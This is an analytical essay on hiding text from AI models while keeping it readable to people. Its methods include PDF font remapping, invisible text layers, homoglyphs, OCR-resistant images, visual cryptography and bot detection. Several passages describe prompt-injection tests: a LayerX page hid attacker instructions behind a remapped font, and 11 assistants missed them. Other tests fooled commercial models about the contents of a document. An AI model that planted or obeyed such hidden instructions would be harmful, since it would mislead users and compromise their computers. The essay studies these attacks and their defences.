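A PDF stores a letter's shape separately from its meaning. The page contains codes, and the font contains a drawing for each code. An optional table lists the character that each code stands for. According to Liu and Ming's *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026), this table is for search and accessibility, and the standard doesn't require it to match the drawings. In one of their examples, code 82 draws an R on the page, but the table lists it as an A, so software that extracts the text gets an A.

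A designer can also change the stored codes and the font together. Spivey's *Obfuscated PDF* gives the example of a font that draws code 66, normally B, as an A. Such a font could also draw code 81 (Q) as an M and code 88 (X) as an L.

| Stored code | 81 | 66 | 81 | 81 | 66 | 88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual character | Q | B | Q | Q | B | X |
| Shape that the font draws | M | A | M | M | A | L |

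With an altered font, a person can see MAMMAL on the page but get QBQQBX when copying the word. The change to the font can be tiny. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) explains that a font can find the drawing for a character by adding an offset to the character's code. The code is 51 for "3" and 97 for "a", so if both start with the same offset, adding 46 to the offset for "3" makes the font draw "a" instead.

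PDFs can also contain text that software extracts but readers can't see. Liu and Ming describe 11 ways to do this, such as placing text outside the page or using a drawing mode that draws nothing visible. Invisible text doesn't conceal anything by itself, because the real text is still in the file. It works better with a remapped font. Spivey suggests covering a scrambled page with random English words in white, which only software would find.

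The security company LayerX built a web page along these lines and tested it in December 2025. The page's code contained a block of gibberish, which a custom font displayed as instructions that would give an attacker control of the reader's computer. The code also contained harmless fan fiction, shrunk to one pixel and coloured like the background to hide it. All 11 assistants in the test, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (versions not named), read the code without displaying the page, missed the instructions and described the page as safe.

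In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested 25 kinds of mismatch on seven commercial services, counting each as successful if it worked at least once in ten tries. Twenty-one worked on GPT-5.4, 15 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 on Gemini 3. A more capable model didn't necessarily help, since the same 15 worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The service extracts the text before these models receive it, so they have nothing to compare it with.

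### Screenshots and ciphers

Working from pictures of the pages avoids these tricks, and Gemini 3's web chat seemed to do so in Liu and Ming's tests. None of the 25 tricks worked on documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages, apparently because the service had switched to extracting text, perhaps to save money. Displaying pages and running OCR on them is slow, taking Liu and Ming more than 20 seconds per document on a collection of academic papers.

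Even without a screenshot, a one-to-one remapping is only a simple substitution cipher. The alphabet can be rearranged in 26! ways (about 4 × 10²⁶), but a solver doesn't need to try them all. QBQQBX has the same pattern of repeated letters as MAMMAL, and the most frequent code in a long English text probably stands for E.

In May 2026, Drew Miller of the legal-software company Tritium tested such a font. Tritium's *Noroboto* describes a font that draws normal letters for codes that Unicode, the standard list of characters, reserves for private use. ChatGPT 5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, broke the first version both by solving the cipher and by finding each letter's original name, which was still in the font file. Spivey also warns about leaving these names in, because Acrobat Reader can use them to recover the text.

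Miller's team then removed the names and gave each letter four codes, picking one at random each time the letter appeared. The six letters of MAMMAL could now have six different codes, which hides the pattern of repeated letters. The team also made the four drawings of each letter slightly different so that a program couldn't match them. These changes seemed to stop the cipher attack, but the leading models, when they had tools and extended reasoning, still read the document by turning it into images and running OCR.

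Changing less of the text worked better. In one test, the page showed "Maryland" while the text layer contained "Delaware". Every platform the team tried gave Delaware as the governing law when given the Word file, and most did when given the PDF. According to Miller, this happens because agents rarely run OCR when the stored text already looks readable.

An author could extend this to a whole document by storing a different, fluent text behind the visible one. That would mislead models that rely on the text layer, but not models given a screenshot. Software can also check for false fonts. Tritium's program draws the letters and digits of an embedded font, runs OCR on the drawings, and flags the font if any character is read as a different one.

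### Lookalike letters and misspelled words

Unicode has many characters that look like an ordinary letter or digit but have a different code. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, tried using them to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini could still answer a well-known question after the researchers swapped nearly every letter, probably because it was in their training data. A single rare character worked better. When the researchers changed x to 7x in a textbook problem and used an unusual lookalike for the 7, ChatGPT ignored the lookalike and proved the textbook version.

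Each of the 69 questions eventually had a disguise that made a chatbot get it wrong, after fewer than two attempts on average. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because new disguises could be tried until one worked. The tests also covered only pasted text, and a screenshot would show the model something very close to a normal 7. They date from May 2026 or earlier, and the model versions are not named.

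Writers can disguise Chinese text in a way that survives a screenshot by changing the visible shapes of the characters. They can split 加 into its two parts, 力 and 口, or use Japanese characters that resemble those parts. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 572 of these altered forms to two people, who identified the original character 99.1% of the time. In September 2026 the researchers reported results for 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that judged whether disguised posts were hateful or abusive. The disguise made moderation less reliable but did not hide most of the text. The models got about a quarter of their previously correct answers wrong, but they also corrected some earlier mistakes, so accuracy was only 5 percentage points lower than on the original posts.

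Misspelling words by sound doesn't reliably stop even small models. The Shape of Code's *An attempt to shroud text from LLMs* (2025) describes a program, tried out at a June 2025 hackathon, that turns "fashion is cyclical" into "phashyon es cycklyq". Grok, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Perplexity all read the test passage. Three models run locally also mostly coped. The smallest was Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Qwen3-1.7B was the first to fail badly, reading the opening word as "phishing".

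That was only one passage, but a larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) altered up to about half of the words in 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, restored most of the phonetic and respelled words regardless of how many were altered. When a sentence contained one unfamiliar code word, the model recovered it only about 40% of the time. Code words are harder because their meaning isn't in the text, but this also shuts out people who don't know the code.

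### Pictures of text that resist OCR

Altering the visible letters is an older idea. In 2012 the designer S. Mun released ZXX, a typeface meant to be unreadable to OCR software. Nguyen, Tran and Huynh, in *Legibility vs. Extractability*, tested three new fonts of this kind at Auckland University of Technology. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini read the first two almost perfectly, while ChatGPT got only 15% to 20% of the characters right. On the third font, whose letters are much more distorted, DeepSeek, Claude and ChatGPT fell to about 5%, but Gemini still read about 90%. People rated that font difficult to read. The tests seem to date from 2025, and the study doesn't give the chatbots' versions.

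The Auckland team had more success with "cloud blur", which blurs the whole page except for a small area around the mouse cursor. At a distance d from the cursor, the amount of blur is

B = β(1 − exp(−d²/2σ²)),

where β is the maximum blur and σ sets the size of the clear area. There is no blur at the cursor itself, and at a distance of 2σ the blur has reached 86% of its maximum. All four chatbots got only about 5% of the characters right, while people rated the text easy to read.

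The comparison is uneven because people could move the cursor, while the chatbots received a single screenshot. Nguyen and colleagues expect the method to keep working because no single frame shows all the text clearly. But a browser agent can move the cursor too. If each position clears a patch of 200 by 100 pixels, for example, 48 screenshots would cover a page of 1,200 by 800. A program may not even need screenshots, because the sample passage in Auckland University of Technology's *OCR-Resistant Font Demonstration* is also in the page as plain text. To prevent copying, a website would have to keep the plain text out of the page.

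Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, presented a system for teachers who don't want students to pass assignments to a chatbot. It turns the text into an image with wider spacing, letters of uneven darkness and a pattern of stripes. They tested it on the programs Tesseract, EasyOCR and the transformer-based GOT-OCR2. The character error rate is the number of single-character corrections a program's output needs, divided by the length of the true text.

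| Program | University assignments: clean → altered | School reading passages: clean → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 2.3% → 100.0% | 1.0% → 38.8% |
| EasyOCR | 6.9% → 55.9% | 7.3% → 81.1% |
| GOT-OCR2 | 30.7% → 48.1% | 0.8% → 90.4% |

On the assignments, Tesseract failed completely, while GOT-OCR2 lost much less accuracy, and its word error rate fell slightly, from 63.3% to 61.9%. But GOT-OCR2 was already misreading the clean assignments, so this result doesn't show that transformers resist the disguise. It read the clean school passages almost perfectly, yet had the highest character error rate of the three on the disguised versions.

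In July 2026, Salaun and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to complete the assignments using the OCR programs' output instead of the images. The share of marks it lost rose from 7.4% to 55.6%. With EasyOCR's output, which had a word error rate of 96.7%, it lost only 22.2%, so ChatGPT could often work from badly garbled text. A student would more likely upload the screenshot itself, and the study didn't test how well a leading model reads that.

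The study also didn't measure how well people read the altered pages. Four experts in typography, design and cognitive psychology looked at samples and found vertical stripes readable but diagonal ones unreadable. The main test set the stripes at an angle of 25 degrees, so the high error rates may come from a design that many people couldn't comfortably read either.

### The cost to blind readers

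Other software can read any text that a screen reader can speak. In *Noroboto and the PDF that lied twice*, van der Slikke-Kirillov points out that copying, screen readers and AI text-extraction tools all rely on the same table in a PDF. If a publisher scrambles that table, a blind reader hears gibberish. False text may be worse, because a blind reader might have no reason to doubt it. In van der Slikke-Kirillov's example, the page shows a settlement of $1,400,000 while the extracted text gives $400.

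The image methods also create problems for people who use screen readers. A screen reader can't speak a picture of text unless the publisher adds a written description, which a bot can also read. Cloud blur requires the reader to see the page and move a mouse. A screen reader might pronounce phonetic misspellings well enough for a listener to follow, but even small models can read them.

Scrambling affects sighted readers too, because a search for "mammal" won't find QBQQBX. The Eclectic Light Company's *PDF without Adobe* (2019) describes how frustrating this can be in an ordinary 2007 thesis, where readers couldn't properly select or search the text. Spivey notes that scrambling a document also scrambles its copyright notice, and suggests adding the notice back in invisible text.

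A publisher could offer a plain version to blind people who prove they need it. But they would have to disclose their disability to each publisher and wait for approval to read what others can open immediately. The publisher would have to run the checks and keep the records safe. Any approved reader could also paste the plain text into a chatbot, so the protection would depend on trusting them not to. A rule against sharing the text with AI models would take away a reading aid that some blind people use.

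Releasing the plain text only to screen readers doesn't keep it from automated readers, because other programs can use the same accessibility interfaces. An audio version is no safer, since speech recognition software has solved reCAPTCHA's spoken challenges. A person could read the document aloud without giving out a file, but that is slow and expensive, and it means sharing private documents with a stranger.

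Spivey makes a more modest case for scrambled PDFs, arguing that they discourage casual copying even though OCR or a little codebreaking undoes them. That may be enough for an author who only wants to make copying inconvenient. But scrambling delays someone with a screenshot tool by only a few seconds, while it may leave a blind reader unable to read the document at all.

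## Could such a channel last in principle?

Most of the disguises described so far have either fallen to a filter, a script or some training, or have not yet faced those attacks. A general argument predicts this pattern. It has three premises:

1. Human eyesight stays much the same from one decade to the next, and a human-only channel has to stay within its limits. Models change every few months.
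2. A program that disguises text also knows the correct answers, so it can supply as many labelled training examples as anyone wants.
3. With enough examples and money, someone can build a model that learns to perceive whatever people perceive.

If all three hold, anyone willing to commit the resources can close any particular gap in perception, and text that depends on that gap is safe only until someone does. The argument does not show how long this takes or whether designers can keep finding new gaps.

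The first premise is the safest. Designers reached the limits of eyesight by 2005, when Chellapilla and colleagues rippled letters until people could no longer read them but a network still could. People can learn an unfamiliar script, but a channel meant for the public can't require them to. Models, however, do not improve steadily. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) cites Meta's comparison of two versions of its video encoder, the part of a model that turns video into tokens. Models with the newer version, V-JEPA 2.1, scored lower on two tests of temporal understanding than models with V-JEPA 2. But the argument requires only that someone who wants to make a model better at one kind of reading can do so.

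The second premise holds for any disguise that a computer applies automatically. Keeping the program secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can write an imitation. Peng and colleagues trained their model on synthetic images made separately from the moderation pictures, and it could then read the real ones. Labeling can also take almost no human work. Kim and colleagues made 509,000 training examples, most of them by altering public videos. A clip of someone opening a rice cooker, played backwards, shows someone closing it, so software can label the reversed clip without anyone watching it. Text that a person disguises by hand is an exception, but nobody can produce many messages that way.

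### Why training worked on blur and failed on motion

The third premise is the doubtful one, because training succeeded on blurred text and failed on moving text. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to read their moderation pictures. After training, the score of a probe that identified hidden Chinese characters from the model's internals rose from 0.718 to 0.975. When the researchers replaced the tokens on and around the letters with average background, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 71.5%, while replacing the same number of other tokens made almost no difference. This suggests that the trained model relied partly on the letters, although it often answered correctly without those tokens.

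By contrast, the two models that Upadhyay and colleagues trained on moving text still scored 0%, possibly because they saw too few videos. An experiment by Kim and colleagues in November 2026 suggests another possible reason. They showed small models two copies of a clip and asked whether one played faster, slower or at the same speed, so guessing would score 33%.

With V-JEPA 2.1, an encoder that processes many frames together, a model trained on ordinary captions and questions scored 33.7%, even though a probe could read the right answer from the encoder's output 87% of the time. Adding training examples about motion and change raised the model's score to 92.8%. With SigLIP, which processes each frame separately, the model scored 34.8% after training on the same examples and only 55.7% after longer training. The encoder limits what a model can learn to read, and the training examples determine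 how much of that it learns.

This could explain the failures on moving noise. If an encoder summarizes each frame and discards the exact positions of the speckles, training the rest of the model can't recover the letters. V-JEPA is not a ready-made solution, because V-JEPA 2 failed even to detect moving text in Upadhyay and colleagues' test, and Kim and colleagues used ordinary videos rather than moving noise.

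Better evidence comes from a much older design, a 1998 model of motion-sensitive cells in the brain. If the frames of a video are stacked like a pack of cards, a moving dot traces a slanted line through the pack, and the slant gives its direction and speed. The model uses filters that respond to these slants. In *Object segmentation from common fate*, Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024) attached a network that outlines moving objects and trained only that network, on 901 realistic videos. They then tested the combination on random dots, which were not in the training videos. The scores measure how well its outlines overlapped with the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match.

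| Motion software | Ordinary videos | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 model | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| GMFlow, the best of 40 optical-flow models on dots | 0.885 | 0.381 |
| FlowFormer++, the best on ordinary videos | 0.908 | 0.092 |

In a separate shape-identification test, the 1998 model did as well as people. Training the added network took two to six hours on one consumer graphics card. Tangemann and colleagues didn't test text or connect their system to a language model, but their result is strong evidence that machines can, in principle, see shapes in moving dots.

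A weaker form of the third premise therefore looks right. Training an existing model on a few hundred examples may fail, and anyone who wants the text may have to replace the model's vision component. At present they would rarely need to do this, because a short optical-flow program can already turn much of this text into an ordinary picture.

### The gap that hasn't closed

If money and examples close perceptual gaps, one of them should have closed long ago. More than a decade ago, researchers found that they could change a picture so slightly that people noticed nothing, yet a neural network would mistake a dog for an aeroplane. Such pictures are called adversarial examples. For a picture x, the change δ has to meet two conditions:

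- the network gives x + δ a wrong label;
- no value in the picture changes by more than a small limit ε.

In the most common test, ε is 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. A network's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still labels correctly after a set of strong attacks has searched for a change within this limit that causes an error. The true figure may be lower, since a better attack might succeed where these failed.

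The standard pictures for this test, CIFAR-10, are only 32 by 32 pixels and belong to only ten classes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe an ordinary network that labels 94.8% of unaltered pictures correctly and has a robust accuracy of 0%. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which adds altered pictures to the training data. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 networks defended this way. On average, they got 87.5% of unaltered pictures right and 53.4% under attack. The most robust, MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, reached 93.6% and 75.3%.

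The defence also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures, where these networks scored on average 7.6 percentage points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The newest of the 98 networks dates from 2024, so better ones may exist by now. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, still described even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved. Large commercial models are vulnerable too. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples of altered pictures that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all misidentified.

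Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. By their measure, real photos of cats vary in only about ten independent ways, while the images that an ordinary network confidently labels as cats vary in about 3,060. Samples of those images look like noise to people. Because the set of them extends in almost every direction, it comes close to every other picture, so a tiny change to a picture of a dog can make the network label it a cat.

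In a simplified model, the researchers calculated how far a random picture is from such a set. The average squared distance fell from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in every direction. Two random pictures are about 512 apart on the same scale. The researchers also measured 18 real networks and found that the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust had about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that reducing the dimensions would fix the problem. But it suggests why extra training examples have helped only slowly, since a network has an enormous number of wrong images to rule out.

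Some designers already use this weakness to keep bots out. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, describes CAPTCHAs that apply such changes to letters, photos and reasoning puzzles. Their makers don't know which model will attempt a puzzle, so they have to hope that a change that fools one model will fool the others. Attackers in the standard robustness tests don't have this difficulty, because they can study the finished network and tailor the change to it.

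### Published text and the order of moves

The tests also give the person who alters the picture the advantage of moving last, but someone who publishes an altered picture moves first, which gives that advantage to the other side.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, made this argument about two programs for protecting photos, Fawkes and LowKey. Both slightly alter a user's photos before the user posts them. A company that trains a face-recognition model on these photos should then fail to recognize the same person in unaltered ones. The events happen in this order:

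1. The user alters a photo and posts it.
2. The company copies the photo, and from then on the user can't change the alteration.
3. The company chooses how to train its model, and can use any method that researchers have discovered in the meantime.

The alteration has to work against every later model for as long as the user's face stays recognizable, while those models need to handle only alterations that people have already made.

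The company can defeat the protection in two ways. It can adapt by running the public program on other people's photos and training a model to treat the altered and unaltered versions alike. The two programs had raised a standard model's error rate to between 55% and 77%, compared with 8% for unprotected users. After this training, the model recognized protected users as accurately as unprotected ones.

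The company can also wait for a better model. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and MagFace, a face-recognition model published in March 2021, defeated it without being trained against it. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of OpenAI's CLIP that the researchers had trained on faces. An updated Fawkes always fooled the model it targeted, but if half of a person's photos carried the older, weaker alteration, that model recognized the person with an error rate of 6%. Users therefore could not regain their protection by switching to the new version.

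The researchers also tested how well alterations to ordinary photos hold up over time. They tailored alterations to four of the leading networks of 2015, and these worked well against other networks of that period but hardly at all against later ones. CLIP itself was still vulnerable to new adversarial examples made specifically for it. People can always find a new change that fools the current model, but old changes stop working, so a weakness can persist for more than a decade while each published protection fails.

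A message in Decoy Font is in the same position as one of these photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that the person altering a picture has the advantage when trying to fool a model already in use, because the model's owner had to choose it first. But for published text, that advantage lasts only until the reader switches to another model.

Giving each user secret random settings might stop a company from adapting, since learning to undo one person's alterations would not help with another's. The researchers knew of no program that did this, and thought a company could defeat it anyway by waiting. They could also detect altered photos with 99.8% precision, so altering a photo can reveal that someone is trying to hide something. Their experiments used tidy photos of celebrities and protected one person at a time, which may have made the company's task easier, but the argument about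 the order of moves doesn't depend on those details.

### Changing the puzzle and raising the price

A live challenge has a better chance of lasting, because the website can replace the puzzle once the attacker has built a solver. Learning one disguise doesn't fully prepare a model for the next. After training, Peng and colleagues' model still had a word error rate of 67% on Illusory VQA, another collection of hidden text. That was down from 178% (the rate can exceed 100% because a model can add words), but it would be a poor result for a solver.

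But the attacker can catch up quickly. In *CaptchaArena*, 600 puzzles of each type were enough to train Qwen3.5-9B, and an attacker without the generator could have people solve that many for $6 to $12. To stay ahead, the website needs a steady supply of designs that people understand at once, that current models fail and that a program can generate. Wang and colleagues hardened one easily solved type of CAPTCHA as a proof of concept, which shows that repairs are possible but not how many more there could be. The supply should also shrink as general-purpose models improve, because those models can attempt an unfamiliar design on the day it appears.

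Cost could deter attackers even when machines can solve a puzzle. If each try costs c and succeeds with probability p, each pass costs c/p on average. At one cent a try and a 5% pass rate, that is 20 cents, more than most spammers could afford. But attackers can instead hire people for roughly 0.6 to 2.5 cents per pass, counting their mistakes, so making a puzzle harder for machines can't raise the price above that. At that price, a million accounts would cost about $6,000 to $25,000, which is enough to discourage abuse that earns a fraction of a cent per account, but not the theft of something valuable.

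An attacker needs only one successful reading of a published text, but delaying that reading can still be enough if the contents soon lose their value. An exam question, for example, needs to stay unreadable to models only until the exam is over.

### A message split across two sheets

A secret can protect a message even if models see everything as well as people do. Moni Naor and Adi Shamir published one way to do this in *Visual Cryptography* (1994). The sender splits a black-and-white picture between two sheets, at least one of them transparent. Each sheet alone looks like random speckles, but the picture appears when the reader lays one over the other.

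The method replaces every pixel of the picture with two half-pixels on each sheet, one black and one clear. For each pixel, the sender tosses a coin to choose which half is black on the first sheet. The second sheet gets the same pattern if the pixel is white and the opposite pattern if it is black.

| Message pixel | Coin | Sheet 1 | Sheet 2 | Both sheets stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Heads | ■□ | ■□ | ■□ |
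| White | Tails | □■ | □■ | □■ |
| Black | Heads | ■□ | □■ | ■■ |
| Black | Tails | □■ | ■□ | ■■ |

In the stacked sheets, white pixels are half black and look grey from a distance, while black pixels are completely black. The reader sees black letters on a grey background and doesn't have to calculate anything.

Suppose that someone has only sheet 2 and sees ■□. Before looking, they thought the pixel was black with probability q. The pattern ■□ appears half the time if the pixel is white and half the time if it is black, so after looking, the probability that it is black is

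½q / (½q + ½(1 − q)) = q.

Either sheet alone reveals nothing about the picture except its size, because each pixel has its own coin toss. Naor and Shamir proved that this holds even against someone with unlimited computing power, so better vision can't help. They also extended the method to any number of sheets, so that a chosen number of them reveals the picture and any fewer reveal nothing.

The proof holds only if the coin tosses are random, nobody else sees both sheets, and the sender uses each pair only once. If the sender reuses sheet 1 for another message, someone who gets both second sheets can stack them and see the letters of both messages, because the patterns match where the two messages have the same colour and are opposite where the colours differ. The proof also covers only secrecy. Someone who can't read the message could still alter it, because swapping the two half-pixels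 on one sheet turns a white pixel black or a black one white.

The method is also awkward to use. The reader must receive one sheet per message in advance through some safe route, carry the sheets around and line each one up precisely with its counterpart.

### A memorized secret

Nicholas Hopper and Manuel Blum, who later co-wrote the 2003 CAPTCHA definition, looked for a method that needs no film. In *Secure Human Identification Protocols* (2001), they asked how a person could prove they know a secret while someone else watches. An ordinary password fails because anyone who sees it once can use it.

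In their protocol, the person memorizes a few positions in a row of digits. The computer, which also knows the positions, shows a row of random zeros and ones. The person adds up the digits in the secret positions and answers 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. In some rounds, chosen at random, the person deliberately gives the wrong answer. For example, with the secret positions 2, 5 and 9:

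| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shown | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three secret digits are all 1, so the sum is 3 and the correct answer is 1. If the person has decided to make an error in this round, they answer 0.

Each round gives an eavesdropper one equation about the positions. If every equation were true, ten independent ones would be enough to solve for ten positions. The errors protect the secret because the eavesdropper doesn't know which equations are false. Hopper and Blum assumed that finding the secret then takes far too long if the row is long enough. Nobody has proved this, so the protocol offers a weaker guarantee than the two sheets do.

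A small secret is also easy to find by trial and error. There are only 120 ways to choose three positions out of ten, and a computer can check each against the recorded answers. With 15 positions out of 200, there are about 1.5 × 10²² possibilities, but a search that assembles the secret from two halves might need only around 10¹³ steps, which is within reach of a well-equipped attacker. Fifteen positions are already a lot for a person to remember and add up without mistakes.

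Guessing is another problem, because each round has only two possible answers. Suppose the person makes deliberate errors in 20% of rounds on average, and the computer accepts anyone who gets at least 28 of 40 rounds right. The person would pass 96% of the time, and someone guessing would pass 0.8% of the time. The guesser's pass rate is 80 times what Chellapilla and Simard were willing to accept for a CAPTCHA. At ten seconds a round, each login would take nearly seven minutes and give an eavesdropper 40 more equations.

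An attacker who can choose the digits can learn the secret much more easily. A fake login page could repeatedly show a row whose only 1 is in position 2. If the person usually answers 1, position 2 is part of the secret. People are also bad at making errors at random, and any pattern in the errors helps the eavesdropper. Hopper and Blum regarded their protocols as impractical for people.

### Who lacks the key

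Both methods keep out anyone who lacks the secret, human or machine, so neither is a human-only channel. A model that has the secret will probably use it better than a person would. Given images of both sheets, a few lines of code can mark matching pairs white and opposite pairs black, which gives a cleaner picture than stacking the sheets. A program that has the secret positions can answer every round instantly and choose its errors properly at random.

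The person who holds the key can also pass it on. A website that uses the Hopper–Blum protocol can't distinguish its user from a browser agent that the user has given the secret to. The protocol checks whether the respondent knows the secret, and it doesn't carry a message.

Two physical sheets have one advantage over ordinary encryption, which usually puts the decoded text on the screen, where an assistant with access to the screen can read it. If the sender displays one sheet on the screen and the reader lays the film over it, the message appears only where the two overlap, and a screenshot contains only random speckles. This protection lasts until a camera captures the stacked sheets or the reader types the message into a program that a model can read.

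## How can websites tell people from bots without puzzles?

Most websites that use a major bot-detection service no longer rely on a puzzle. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) checked about 350,000 popular home pages and found one of four such services on 35,786. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which never shows a puzzle, accounted for 67% of these, followed by the older reCAPTCHA v2 (25%), Cloudflare's Turnstile (5%) and hCaptcha (3%). Websites usually put these checks on sign-up and payment pages, which the researchers didn't visit, so the true number of websites using them must be higher.

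### Scoring the visitor

reCAPTCHA v3 works in the background:

1. The page loads a script from Google, which collects information about the browser and about what the visitor does.
2. When the visitor submits a form, the script obtains a token, a string of characters that stands for this visit.
3. The website's server sends the token to Google and gets back a score from 0.0 to 1.0. A low score means that the visitor is probably a bot.
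4. The website decides what to do with the score. Google's default cut-off is 0.5, but a bank could set a higher one, or ask doubtful visitors for a code sent to their phone.

Turnstile also runs its checks in the background, mainly to test whether the browser is genuine. Some websites show it as a checkbox, and others don't show it.

None of the information behind such a verdict is conclusive. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) explains that every request reveals an IP address and browsers usually add details such as their name and version. But one IP address may belong to a single bot or to a whole office. According to Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, bots often reveal themselves by typing at an unnaturally even pace, never going back to correct anything, and clicking with perfect precision. But bot operators can fake much of this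 information, and United Nations University notes that free software can already make an automated browser look like an ordinary one. Companies that collect these details to stop bots can also use them to track customers from one website to the next.

Roundtable, which sells a bot detector called Proof of Human, benchmarked it against four competitors. The test dates from July 2025 or later, because it includes ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released that month. Simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents each made up a third of the bots. They carried out five tasks, such as signing up for an account or writing a review, and each detector faced 150 sessions. Proof of Human caught about 87% of them. reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha came next, and Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro came last. The lowest score was 33%, which a detector would get by catching every simple script and nothing else.

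The seller designed this test and ran each detector only ten times on each combination of task and bot type. Roundtable also counted hCaptcha as successful whenever it showed a challenge that the bot didn't solve. Many agents refused to attempt the challenges, but most could solve them easily when they tried, so Roundtable treats hCaptcha's result as an upper bound.

A bigger problem is that the test included no people, so a program that flagged every visitor as a bot would have scored 100%. The same is true of a test that Resemble AI, another seller, published in late 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, reports those rates for six rival tools and at least 98.8% for Resemble's own. The company gave neither a sample size nor an error rate for people. The error rate matters because if a tool wrongly flags 1% of people, a shop with a million human visitors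 turns away 10,000 of them.

Ousat and colleagues, who don't sell a detector, ran the same agents in different browsers and found a likely reason why test results vary so much. reCAPTCHA v3 gave the agents 0.1 in a freshly installed browser and between 0.7 and 1.0 in one with a long history of ordinary use. Turnstile's result depended more on how the agent's software operated the browser. The choice of model made no difference to the score. With four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3-0324, every run that submitted the form scored at least 0.9.

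The score therefore reflected the browser's history more than the current visitor. An agent running in someone's everyday browser may pass without any disguise, so a detection rate for "AI agents" means little unless the tester also describes the browser. The researchers didn't test people, but someone using a new computer or a private browsing window also lacks that history and could get a low score.

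### Hiring someone to pass

Many websites have weaker defenses than this. In September 2026, the bot-detection company DataDome reported that nearly two-thirds of the websites it had tested with its own bots failed every test (Pogorelec, 2026). Even when a website's check works, a bot's operator can pay someone else to pass it.

A solving service receives the details of a challenge and returns an answer or a token that lets the bot continue. These services use people, software or both. Ousat and colleagues found that seven popular services charged between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000 solved challenges, compared with $5 to $20 in older measurements.

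All seven services passed reCAPTCHA v2 in all 100 trials, and the six that offered Turnstile passed it every time. Only two accepted hCaptcha challenges, and the success rate of one fell to 58% on the harder version. The services passed reCAPTCHA v3 only 23% of the time on average, probably because Google scores the visit itself, and a token obtained on another computer lacks the visitor's history.

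These services limit what we can learn from testing models on puzzles, because a bot operator whose model fails can pay a person for the answer. Even if no software could solve a puzzle, a correct answer would show only that a person had helped for a few seconds, perhaps from another continent.

hCaptcha (2026) defends its challenges on different grounds, arguing that they raise an attacker's costs and slow attacks down. That is a much weaker claim than being able to tell who is human.

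### Making every visitor pay in computing time

A website can also make every visitor's browser do a small amount of computation. In a proof-of-work check, the server sends a random string, and the browser has to find a number that, when combined with the string and run through SHA-256, gives an output starting with k zeros. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. There is no known shortcut, so the browser tries one number after another. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the search takes 2ᵏ tries on average, while the server can check the answer by running SHA-256 once. With k = 20, the browser needs about a million tries, which takes two seconds at 500,000 tries a second.

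tiagozip (2026), in *Cap*, describes an open-source system of this kind that recorded a billion solves in the first three months of 2026. The examples on its website range from 1.7 seconds for a browser on a Mac to 3.2 seconds for Chrome on an Android phone, so people with slower devices pay more.

But as ramimac.me's *A History of Human Interaction Proofs* points out, proof-of-work doesn't show that a visitor is human. A computer does the work either way. If an attacker rents processors for 5 cents an hour, a million two-second puzzles cost about $28. Such prices may discourage someone who wants to send billions of requests, but few people who want a million accounts. Cap therefore also has the server send small programs that test whether the browser is genuine.

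### Asking the manufacturer

Device attestation relies on the company that made the visitor's phone or computer. Apple and Cloudflare introduced a version called Private Access Tokens in 2022. It works roughly like this:

1. The website asks the visitor's phone for a token.
2. The phone makes up a random token, disguises it, and contacts Apple, which checks that the device is genuine.
3. An issuer, either Cloudflare or another delivery company called Fastly, signs the disguised token.
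4. The phone removes the disguise and gives the signed token to the website, which checks the signature.

The disguise is a blind signature. To see how it works with small numbers, suppose the issuer publishes N = 33 and e = 3 and keeps d = 7 secret. It chose these numbers so that raising a number to the power 3 and then to the power 7 gives back the original number, as long as you keep only the remainder after dividing by 33 at each step. The phone picks 5 as its token and 2 as a random disguise.

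| Who | Calculation | Remainder after dividing by 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone disguises the token | 5 × 2³ = 40 | 7 |
| Issuer signs what it received | 7⁷ | 28 |
| Phone removes the disguise | 28 ÷ 2 | 14 |
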